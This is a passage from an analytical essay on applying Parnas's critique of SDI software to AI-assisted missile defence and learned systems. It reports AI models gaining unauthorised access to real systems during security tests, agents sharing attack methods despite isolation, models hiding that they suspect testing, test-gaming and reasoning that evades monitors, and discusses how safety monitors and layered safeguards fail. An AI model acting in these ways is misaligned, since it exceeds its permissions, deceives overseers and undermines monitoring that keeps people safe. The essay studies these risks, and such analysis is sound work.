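A less reliable safeguard can be the better choice if it fails in different cases. Suppose a company's first safeguard misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. One candidate for a second safeguard misses only 5 per cent, but the first also misses most of those, so 4 per cent of all harmful actions get past both. Another candidate misses 20 per cent, but independently of the first, so 2 per cent get past both. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often give priority to techniques that fail in different cases, even if they are less reliable.

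Safeguards that work in different ways are more likely to fail in different cases. A convincing false invoice for more than $100 might fool both an AI monitor and the employee who approves payments, but a program that blocks every payment above $100 would stop it. That program would miss a series of smaller frauds, which the monitor might detect. Two AI monitors from different companies would probably share more weaknesses than the monitor and the program do.

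Layers of defence need to differ in whatever is likely to cause their mistakes. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so any misunderstanding of the problem could have appeared in each. In another project, researchers wrote two specifications independently and compared them mathematically, which exposed mistakes before anyone wrote the programs. An AI developer could similarly ask separate groups to define harmful behaviour and train a monitor on each definition. Cases where the monitors disagreed would show where the definitions differed.

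Layers of defence also have to stay separate in use. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face, but within hours they had shared a method that worked. If one AI system can pass information to the system that checks it, a weakness in one can become a weakness in both.

Disagreement between layers is most useful when there is a safe way to respond. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew could still land safely with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed. SDI had no comparable safe response, because holding fire could let a warhead through and firing could waste a shot on a decoy. An AI agent, by contrast, can often wait while a person looks into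 the disagreement. But if both programs make the same mistake, their results match and the error goes undetected. Knight and Leveson cite a finding that about half of the European systems using redundant software had faults common to more than one version.

Developers can look for such faults by giving every safeguard the same harmful requests and counting how many get past all of them. To meet a standard of 1 in 1,000, they again need about 3,000 representative tests, so they lose the reduction in testing that independent layers seemed to offer. That many tests is feasible for everyday misuse of a chatbot. But the requests also have to include whatever might defeat all the layers at once, which an attacker who adapts will be looking for. If the common cause is a model that behaves well until it can take control, joint tests may never trigger the failure. Developers then have to judge from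 how each layer works whether it would still hold after the others had failed.

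## Golden Dome and autonomous weapons

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, now called Golden Dome. Like SDI, it would have several layers of defence, including interceptors in orbit. This time officials also want AI to help run it. Both arguments in the 1985 critique therefore apply, because nobody can rehearse the war Golden Dome is meant for or fully understand how a learned system reaches its answers.

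### What the software would decide

The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design. Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* describes slides from an industry briefing that showed a layer in space, existing regional defences and extra protection for especially valuable places. Command-and-control software, which does the job that SDI's planners called battle management, would have to connect them. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called the software the "secret sauce", according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). A group of nine companies is guiding the software's development.

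Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in this software. One likely use is telling warheads from decoys. That month the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for AI that could combine radar, video and intelligence reports into a picture of missile threats within five seconds. The unit wrote in its request that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The request concerned space and missile threats in general, but Golden Dome would need the same ability.

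Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy sends 20 warheads and 180 decoys, and the defence has 60 interceptors that always hit their targets. If the defence can't tell warheads from decoys, it will destroy about 6 warheads. Software that recognises 90 per cent of the warheads and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads would pick out 36 objects. The defence could shoot at all of them and destroy 18 warheads. But if the enemy built decoys that fooled the software 90 per cent of the time, the software would pick out 180 objects, and the defence would again destroy only about 6 warheads.

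The Defense Innovation Unit wants the AI to attach a confidence score to each alert. Engineers can check these scores on test flights with decoys they have built. If the software gives each of 100 objects a 90 per cent chance of being a warhead, about 90 of them should be warheads. But scores that are accurate for those decoys may be badly wrong for a decoy the enemy has kept secret.

The software would also have to assign interceptors to targets. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) explains why this is hard for interceptors in orbit. They can reach a rising missile only while its engine is burning, and only if their orbits have brought them close enough. In a large attack, the software would have to match interceptors to hundreds of missiles in seconds, leaving people no time to decide on each shot.

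Guetlein described his solution on 14 September 2026. In peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", meaning that people would make the decisions. As a threat accelerated, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but object that this leaves out who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an enemy has learned what triggers the change. They add that the contracts so far have paid for interceptors, satellites and launches, and that none mentions a rule for connecting sensors to weapons or a test to prove the rule works.

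Guetlein's plan also means that operators would have the least experience using the automated mode when the country needed it most. Engineers could partly make up for this by letting the software choose targets in peacetime without firing, and comparing its choices with those of human operators. They would learn how it handled satellite launches and falling debris, but not how it would handle a mass attack.

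### Parnas's six characteristics today

Parnas first argued that nobody could know the targets in advance. SDI's planners worried mainly about the Soviet Union, while Golden Dome has to deal with weapons from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, and possibly with drones. Interceptors have improved a great deal, and David Wright, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that they can now hit "a bullet with a bullet" fairly often under good circumstances. That makes it easier to destroy a warhead once the software has found it, but the enemy still chooses the decoys, so the software's designers still can't know the targets in advance.

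The computers and sensors would still be under attack. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists says that every satellite an enemy disables leaves a gap in the defence, and that a nuclear explosion in space could disable many at once. Guetlein wants to spread the system's functions over many separate parts, which should help it survive the loss of a few. This helps much less against an explosion that damages all of them, because extra layers add almost no protection against failures with a common cause.

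Realistic testing has become easier for small attacks, but a full nuclear attack is still as impossible to stage as it was in 1985. Israel's defences reportedly stopped about 85 per cent of the ballistic missiles and drones that Iran launched in June 2025, so engineers now have results from combat as well as tests. But Israel was defending an area about the size of New Jersey against one enemy, whose conventional missiles carried few or no decoys. If 100 nuclear warheads approached the United States, a defence that stopped 85 per cent would let 15 through.

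The chance to repair software during a war has improved more than anything else on Parnas's list. *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Navy, which once had to fly programmers out to its ships, updated the software of its Aegis air-defence system on a ship at sea. Programmers would have time to correct mistakes if an enemy fired a few missiles every night for a month, but not if it launched everything at once, because the missiles would still arrive in about half an hour.

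Faster computers have eased the fifth difficulty, the deadlines, but the missile's speed still limits the time available. An American Physical Society report of March 2025 concluded that a defence cannot stop a rising missile unless it confidently detects the launch within 45 seconds and determines the missile's path within another 20. Engineers still can't know the heaviest load the software will face.

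The last characteristic, size, has probably become a bigger problem. Officials expect Golden Dome to be one of the most complex systems the Pentagon has built. It would connect new weapons to older ones that several armed services developed separately and will keep changing. AI can now write and check much of the code, which should reduce ordinary programming errors. Schmidt and Guertin worry more about connections between systems, because parts that pass their own tests may still fail when they work together.

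How far Parnas's argument applies to Golden Dome therefore depends on the attack it has to stop. If that is a few missiles from North Korea, the system would resemble other military software, which engineers can test with real targets and correct between attacks. It would be in almost the same position as SDI if it faced hundreds of Russian warheads. Trump has said that he is "completing the job" Reagan started, which suggests that Golden Dome is meant to stop a large Russian attack. But the Pentagon has not revealed what fraction of incoming missiles the system should stop, so nobody can say yet how much testing would be enough.

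### The first large tests

The Golden Dome office held its first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said in August that the tests "were designed to validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons. He said the office had also wanted to strain the test ranges with the biggest tests ever held there. Guetlein called the results very promising.

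Gibson described the purpose of the tests, but neither officer gave detailed results, so it is unclear how many targets the software tracked, whether any were decoys, or how often it chose correctly. Even if both tests had gone perfectly and had closely resembled a real attack, two successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The tests also could not have shown how the software directs interceptors in orbit, because no such interceptors existed yet. The Space Force has agreements with 12 companies to build prototypes by 2028.

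The tests were still worth holding, because an early test with a few real radars and weapons is a good way to find faults in the connections between them. Gibson said that his office wanted to "learn where failure is". He planned larger and more complex tests over the following year if Congress funded them. Officials had earlier scheduled the first major test of the whole system for the last quarter of 2028.

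Simulation will have to cover most of what these tests leave out. Schmidt and Guertin describe how long it took to build a trustworthy simulator for a single aircraft, the F-35 fighter. Engineers underestimated the task and abandoned their first design. The second version became a model for other programmes, but it was ready only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 F-35s. Its designers could compare the simulator with an aircraft that pilots were already flying. Golden Dome's designers can compare a simulated interceptor with a real one, but they have no real mass attack to compare with a simulated one.

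### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to check the Pentagon's large weapons programmes independently. By law its leaders must approve the test plans for these programmes and report the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended all its contractor support. The office oversaw more than 250 programmes, so each remaining employee would have had to cover more than five, up from fewer than three.

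Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-statutory functions" and that the cuts could save more than $300 million a year. Several unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said there were other reasons too. They said the armed services had long resented the office, and that its recent decision to add Golden Dome to its list had finally provoked the cuts. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and politically motivated.

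Several sources gave this account, and it is plausible, but nobody has published a document that confirms it. Hegseth could have wanted both to save money and to free Golden Dome from scrutiny. Whatever his motive, the office had half as many people to examine one of the most complicated weapons programmes in history. Wright pointed out that Golden Dome is also exempt from the usual "fly before you buy" rules, which are meant to stop the Pentagon from buying weapons before it knows they work.

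Some Pentagon leaders argue that a smaller staff will push the office to automate more of its work. Schmidt and Guertin, who have each run the office, reply that the tools for automating realistic tests are still close to prototypes, and that cutting experienced testers before the tools are ready would leave gaps in testing. Although they might be expected to defend their old office, their concern is reasonable for software that faces an intelligent enemy, because testers have to think of attacks that the designers did not.

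### What the policy on autonomous weapons requires

American policy does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

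The directive does require realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Officials must identify any later changes to the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing, and arrange that testing. The directive makes the operational test office responsible for judging whether the major weapons it oversees have met these standards, so the cuts to that office also weakened enforcement of the directive.

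Parnas might have endorsed much of that list, but he would have denied that any test could provide the confidence needed for a shield against a full nuclear attack. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient", so officials are free to accept a few tests and a simulation.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before the military starts to use them. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks are an exception if a human operator supervises them and their targets are objects rather than people. An automatic gun that shoots down rockets above a base would qualify. It is less clear that "local defense" could include orbital interceptors that protect a whole continent. The exception removes only the senior review, so the testing rules would apply either way.

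The review has had little visible effect. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of it for "urgent military need". It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers.

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year as AI advanced. In July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new version by December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its testing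 rules.

The Pentagon is hurrying to use more autonomous weapons. It plans to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed how far to trust AI with weapons. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, including on classified networks. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

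Missile defence was central to the argument. In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two versions of Amodei's reply. People familiar with the administration said he had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman called the first version "patently false" and said every contract the company had proposed would have allowed its models to support missile defence.

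SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which Michael later gave his own account. He connected the dispute to Golden Dome and imagined that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and target a weapon. Anthropic had agreed to an exception for that case and then to another for drone swarms. But Michael said exceptions did not work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

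His account leaves open what Amodei said in December, but it supports Anthropic's claim that it had offered an exception for missile defence. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about who should decide on uses that neither had foreseen. Michael's complaint resembles Parnas's first point in that both men thought nobody could list the important cases in advance. Parnas had cited this as a reason to distrust the software, but Michael wanted the supplier's restrictions removed because of it.

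The 90-second scenario is a good argument for allowing automation, because if no person could respond in time, even an unreliable program might be better than nothing. But the scenario doesn't show that the program would work, and it covers only the danger of shooting at the wrong thing. Even that danger may be greater than Michael suggested, because a rising rocket could be carrying a satellite or a crew. And if a government takes more risks because it trusts its missile defense, the system could help cause an attack and then miss a warhead, with catastrophic results.

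On 26 February Amodei published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense). He wrote that partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, were vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he said today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

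Amodei defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets with no human involved. An automatic missile defence would fit that definition, so Anthropic was prepared to allow a use that it appears to call unreliable in its own statement. The company can defend this by arguing that the targets are missiles and that people would be too slow. Michael's reasoning is similar, so the two sides disagreed less about Golden Dome than their public quarrel suggested.

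### From the designation to the courts

The next day, 27 February, and on 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. In June, Trump's memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wanted to limit how the government used their products, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains.

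Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had relied on two different legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge called the government's evidence "slim".

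On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

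Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. It argued that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. At the start of December, Anthropic had won one case and lost the other, and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude. A final ruling would settle what the government may do to a supplier, but not whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

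Katsas's reasoning raises a problem that Parnas did not discuss. Parnas assumed that programmers wanted their program to work and might fail. The Pentagon also feared that a supplier might deliberately change a model. Its engineers would struggle to rule this out by inspecting the model, because nobody can read a learned system's behaviour directly from its numerical weights. Testing each new version would catch a model that openly refused to help, but could miss one that refused only in rare situations.

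### Amodei's claim and Parnas's

Amodei and Parnas both objected to relying on software in war, but Amodei objected to the AI systems of February 2026 and expected better ones to follow. Claude Mythos 5's attack on real people during a test that July lent his objection some support, since a weapon that mistook real people for simulated ones could kill someone. Later models may not make that mistake, in which case his objection would be out of date.

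Parnas's objection would still apply after such an improvement, because a more capable model does not make a nuclear attack any easier to rehearse. His argument did not depend on what programmers could do in 1985, so he could apply it to any software foreseeable at the time.

The difference matters most for weapons that armies use often. A drone that picks its own targets might fly thousands of missions, and investigators could count its mistakes and correct them. If its record became good enough, Amodei's reliability objection would no longer apply, although he also wanted proper oversight and doubted that such weapons could match the judgement of trained soldiers. Parnas's argument about SDI would not rule out trusting the drone either, because that trust would come from use and repair.

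That record would not carry over to a shield against a mass nuclear attack. An AI system might pass every test the Pentagon could devise, and do well in several small wars, before it faced its first attack with hundreds of warheads and unfamiliar decoys. Amodei might be satisfied that the system was reliable in the conditions where it had been tried, but Parnas would still ask how anyone knew what it would do in a mass attack.

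## How a learned system differs from written battle-management software

Parnas was discussing programs that people write line by line. His most basic reason for distrusting them was that, unlike bridges, they do not behave continuously, so engineers cannot use a few tested cases to predict how they will behave in untested ones. Neural networks mostly compute continuous functions, so they might seem more like bridges than like programs.

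### Continuous but steep

A continuous function's output changes very little if the change in its input is small enough. But "small enough" may be far smaller than the gap between two tests. To reason like a bridge engineer, a tester also needs a limit on how steep the function can be, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz bound. A function f has a Lipschitz bound of K if, for any two inputs x and y,

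|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y|.

Suppose a network scores objects from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble a warhead, using only their brightness, which also runs from 0 to 1. The defence fires at anything that scores above 0.5. Engineers test the network on warheads of various brightnesses, and each scores 0.9, so the score would have to fall by 0.4 before the defence missed one. Let K be the most the score can change per unit of brightness. If K is 10, the score can fall that far only if brightness changes by at least 0.04, so 13 evenly spaced tests can rule out a miss anywhere in the range. If K is 1,000, a change of 0.0004 is enough, and the engineers need about 1,250 tests. With only 13, the score could drop to zero and recover between two neighbouring tests, even if the function is continuous.

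Most networks have far more than one input. With ten inputs, the engineers would have to test every combination of 13 values for each, or about 138 billion cases, even if K were only 10. (Distance here means the largest difference between two objects in any one input.) A small photograph supplies 150,000 inputs. The weighted sum that recognised a school bus was about as smooth as a function can be, yet an attacker could lower it by 6 with changes nobody would see.

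Developers also rarely know K. The usual upper limit for a whole network is the product of the limits for its successive blocks, so it grows with depth, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains. If each of 100 blocks can at most double a difference, the limit for the network is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The true maximum may be far lower, because an input that causes the largest increase in one block seldom does so in all the others. But calculating it exactly is NP-hard, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. Researchers can measure the slope at a sample of inputs, but this gives only a lower limit on K, as *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, because the sample may miss a steeper place, just as ordinary tests may miss a failure.

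Another approach is to build a network with a low bound from the start. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried this with small language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next piece of text correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. The researchers had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ before their model matched the ordinary one. A bound that large is useless as a guarantee in practice, although the model seemed to behave much better than the bound required. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

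Low bounds help where developers can achieve them. In the same study, two simple image classifiers were equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger deliberate changes to the pictures.

Even a low bound would leave a gap for a language model, because words are discrete. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, and no instruction lies halfway between the two versions. The model turns words into numbers and performs a mostly continuous calculation, but then it has to pick one word or one action, such as deleting a folder or leaving it alone.

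One advantage of continuity is that researchers can sometimes detect a failure before it happens. A written program that fails on exactly one input may work perfectly on all neighbouring inputs, so testers get no warning. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, so researchers can notice that a harmful answer has become more likely before the model gives it. The methods for forecasting rare failures depend on this. Continuity therefore weakens Parnas's argument a little where researchers know how to measure the failure, but they still can't infer from a few tests what a network will do everywhere else.

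### Correcting a bug and changing a tendency

Investigators traced the failure of Ariane 5's first flight to a single number conversion, which programmers could correct. Failures of learned systems seldom have such a precise cause.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because a test environment run by another organisation was misconfigured. An engineer can find a wrong setting and change it. But Anthropic also blamed two tendencies in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. No one can remove these tendencies by deleting a line of code. Researchers have to test a model in many situations, count how often it misbehaves,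 retrain it and count again.

Programmers can begin to check a bug fix by running the input that used to fail. Researchers who retrain a model to reduce a bad tendency have to compare how often it appears before and after. If the rate falls from 2 per cent of cases to 1 per cent, they need about 2,300 tests of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Retraining can also change a large share of the model's numbers at once, so researchers have no short list of changes to check for side effects. But it can improve the model's behaviour in thousands of situations that nobody listed, which correcting one line of a program rarely does.

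David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, argued in *AI Is Not Software* (2024) that AI differs enough from software to belong in a category of its own. Programmers decide what a program should do and write instructions for it. AI developers choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm then "grows" a set of numbers that no person chose or has seen. Nobody specifies the model's features beforehand. If developers dislike the result, they usually train it further or change how they prompt it. Manheim compared models to wedding photographs, which people take, edit and store with software but which are not software themselves.

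Commenters on the article objected that a model can do nothing without code to run it, and that ordinary programs contain data too, such as the pictures in a video game. One wrote that much conventional software is also buggy, unpredictable and hard to understand. Another pointed out that engineers already know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A self-driving car, for example, can have ordinary software that applies the brakes when the learned part's reading of the scene is uncertain. Manheim agreed that this kind of engineering applies to AI, but thought engineers would do it badly if they expected AI to fail the way software does.

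The reply Manheim liked best compared calling an AI system software to calling a person chemistry. Both descriptions are true but seldom help explain what the system or the person does. Manheim later restated the argument with help from Abram Demski, conceding that the original claim was in a sense wrong. In the new version, AI relates to software as software relates to hardware. Every program is physically a pattern in a machine's circuits, but programmers needed ideas, such as variables and algorithms, that circuit designers had not used. Manheim adopted a reader's suggestion to call systems that need another new set of ideas "deepware".

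Kang and Shaw (2024), software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, made the fullest case for the other side in *tl;dr*, though they were not answering Manheim. They argued that software engineering already copes with everything that supposedly makes AI different. Most conventional components are opaque in practice, because their users often don't have the code and could not read all of it if they did. Online services change without notice. Many systems have never had a precise specification, so people judge them by whether they are fit for their purpose.

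Kang and Shaw also cited a finding that bugs in the code caused only about 3 per cent of software accidents, and that most of the rest came from misunderstood requirements and designs that were hard to use. In 1993 a Lufthansa airliner overran a runway, and two people died. The software worked as designed, but it used wheel speed to judge whether the plane had landed, and the wheels were sliding on water. There is a real difference between a bug that programmers can find and a tendency that researchers can only measure, but it applies to only a small share of the failures of written software.

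Parnas's argument doesn't depend on whether AI counts as software. Kang and Shaw would tolerate AI's errors where people supervise it closely and mistakes do little harm. They still think formal specifications and proofs are worthwhile where a failure would be grave and people would have little chance to step in. SDI's software would have been an extreme example, as would an AI system with power that nobody could take back. Kang and Shaw's reply works well for most uses of AI, but Parnas's objection still largely applies to uses that resemble SDI. Learned tendencies make those cases harder, because developers may make a failure rare without being able to show that they have removed it.

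### What people can inspect

SDI's programmers could at least have read their program. Reading 10 million lines at 200 lines an hour takes 50,000 hours, or about three months for a team of 100. Working out how distant parts of the program affected one another would have taken far longer, and other teams would have been changing those parts in the meantime. But a reviewer who wanted to know how the program handled a missile seen only five times could have found the filter that discarded it.

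A learned system consists mainly of numbers, often many billions of them, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could look up. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. As testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one of the field's founding papers compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If researchers succeeded completely, a network would be about as easy to inspect as SDI's software.

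Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had focused on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

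Another reason besides difficulty, Lindsey wrote, was that investigators increasingly need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, such as attacking real computer systems. The model's written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

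Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that Anthropic uses. It starts with two copies of the model. One learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. If the activity includes a suspicion that a question is a test, but the first copy writes only "a question about cooking", the second cannot rebuild that part, so training favours descriptions that mention the suspicion.

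Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers needed to confirm their findings with other techniques, and did, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and never directly rewards a description for being true. Two copies could in principle come to use the same words in a sense that a human reader would not understand. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

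Some researchers think the original goal is closer than it looks. In 2023 a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, the small units that make up much of a network. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. (The newer figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.) Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs developed them from a single one. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

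Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages come from preliminary checks. A neuron's description may also be incomplete, because it depends on which texts researchers studied. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes a neuron for Colorado that in rare cases responds to tornadoes. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings hold for models whose designs are secret.

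If Cammarata is right and researchers soon explain every neuron, they will know something like what each line of a program does. Parnas worried about how millions of lines of SDI's software would act together in a situation nobody had foreseen. He never complained that the individual lines would be unreadable. Explaining every neuron would therefore leave AI developers about where SDI's programmers would have started, though with AI agents to help them read. Until researchers can explain every neuron, a learned system is harder to inspect than SDI's software would have been, which strengthens Parnas's argument.

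### The experience of earlier systems

In another essay, Parnas argued that good design methods depend on experience with similar systems. His own best-known method, information hiding, isolates in one part of a program each decision that is likely to change. If only one part depends on how the radar reports positions, programmers have to rewrite only that part when the radar is replaced. But they have to predict which decisions will change, usually from experience with earlier systems of the same kind, and nobody had built anything like SDI.

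AI developers have trained many generations of models, and more than a billion people use AI. At a billion conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 100 million conversations happens about ten times daily. Users will report some of these failures, and developers can then look for others like them. No programmer of military software in 1985 had a comparable supply of mistakes to study. For everyday failures, this difference weakens Parnas's argument more than any other.

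But experience with a learned system goes out of date quickly, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually expect the next model of a wing to behave much like the last. A developer who had learned from Claude Fable 5.1 that announcing a test hardly affects cheating would have been badly wrong about Fable 5.2, the next version.

Nobody has experience with an AI system that people could no longer control, and adding users won't provide it. Developers do have experience with systems that come increasingly close to that point, which SDI's engineers lacked, but people disagree about how much of it will apply to a system beyond human control. AI developers are therefore better placed than SDI's engineers were on the question that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but nobody can measure beforehand by how much.

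### Parnas's forecasts

Parnas told the SDI office not to expect AI or automatic programming to solve its software problem. These judgements have held up poorly as forecasts about technology.

He expected that success on one AI problem would help little with the next. Developers now use the same basic kind of network, the transformer, for text, speech, pictures and Go. Success in one of these fields has repeatedly led to success in another.

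Parnas was also sceptical of automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program. He regarded the term as a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than people had used before. Early programmers had to spell out every step the machine took. Later languages let them write a formula and left the steps to a compiler. Parnas expected further advances of this kind to help, but not to transform software's reliability.

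AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, a much larger change than Parnas foresaw. More recent experts underestimated it too; in 2024 Kang and Shaw expected AI mainly to take over routine code. Parnas's definition has held up better than his forecast. A commenter on Manheim's second article observed that plain-language instructions are the highest-level programming language one could imagine, and Kang and Shaw also described AI coding as another rise in the level of abstraction.

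Unlike earlier programming languages, plain language is vague. A compiler translates a formula that already has an exact meaning. An AI agent told to "ignore false alarms" has to decide what counts as one, and may decide wrongly without anyone noticing. The programmer therefore has much more to check, despite writing much less.

His forecast about mathematical proofs has also held up poorly. Researchers have since verified programs many times longer than those verified in 1985, and an article listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page is about language models making verification feasible at a much larger scale.

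Parnas's advice on how to spend research money depended on these forecasts. If the SDI office had had the AI of 2026, it could have produced millions of lines of code far faster and with fewer ordinary mistakes, and it would have been foolish not to use that AI. His claim that size would make errors more likely is also somewhat weaker.

The conclusion that nobody could trust the software mostly did not depend on the limits of human programmers. An AI agent that writes 10 million lines of code in a week still needs information about how Soviet decoys behave, or it must rely on assumptions. It can simulate a million battles, but it cannot stage the real battle to test the software.

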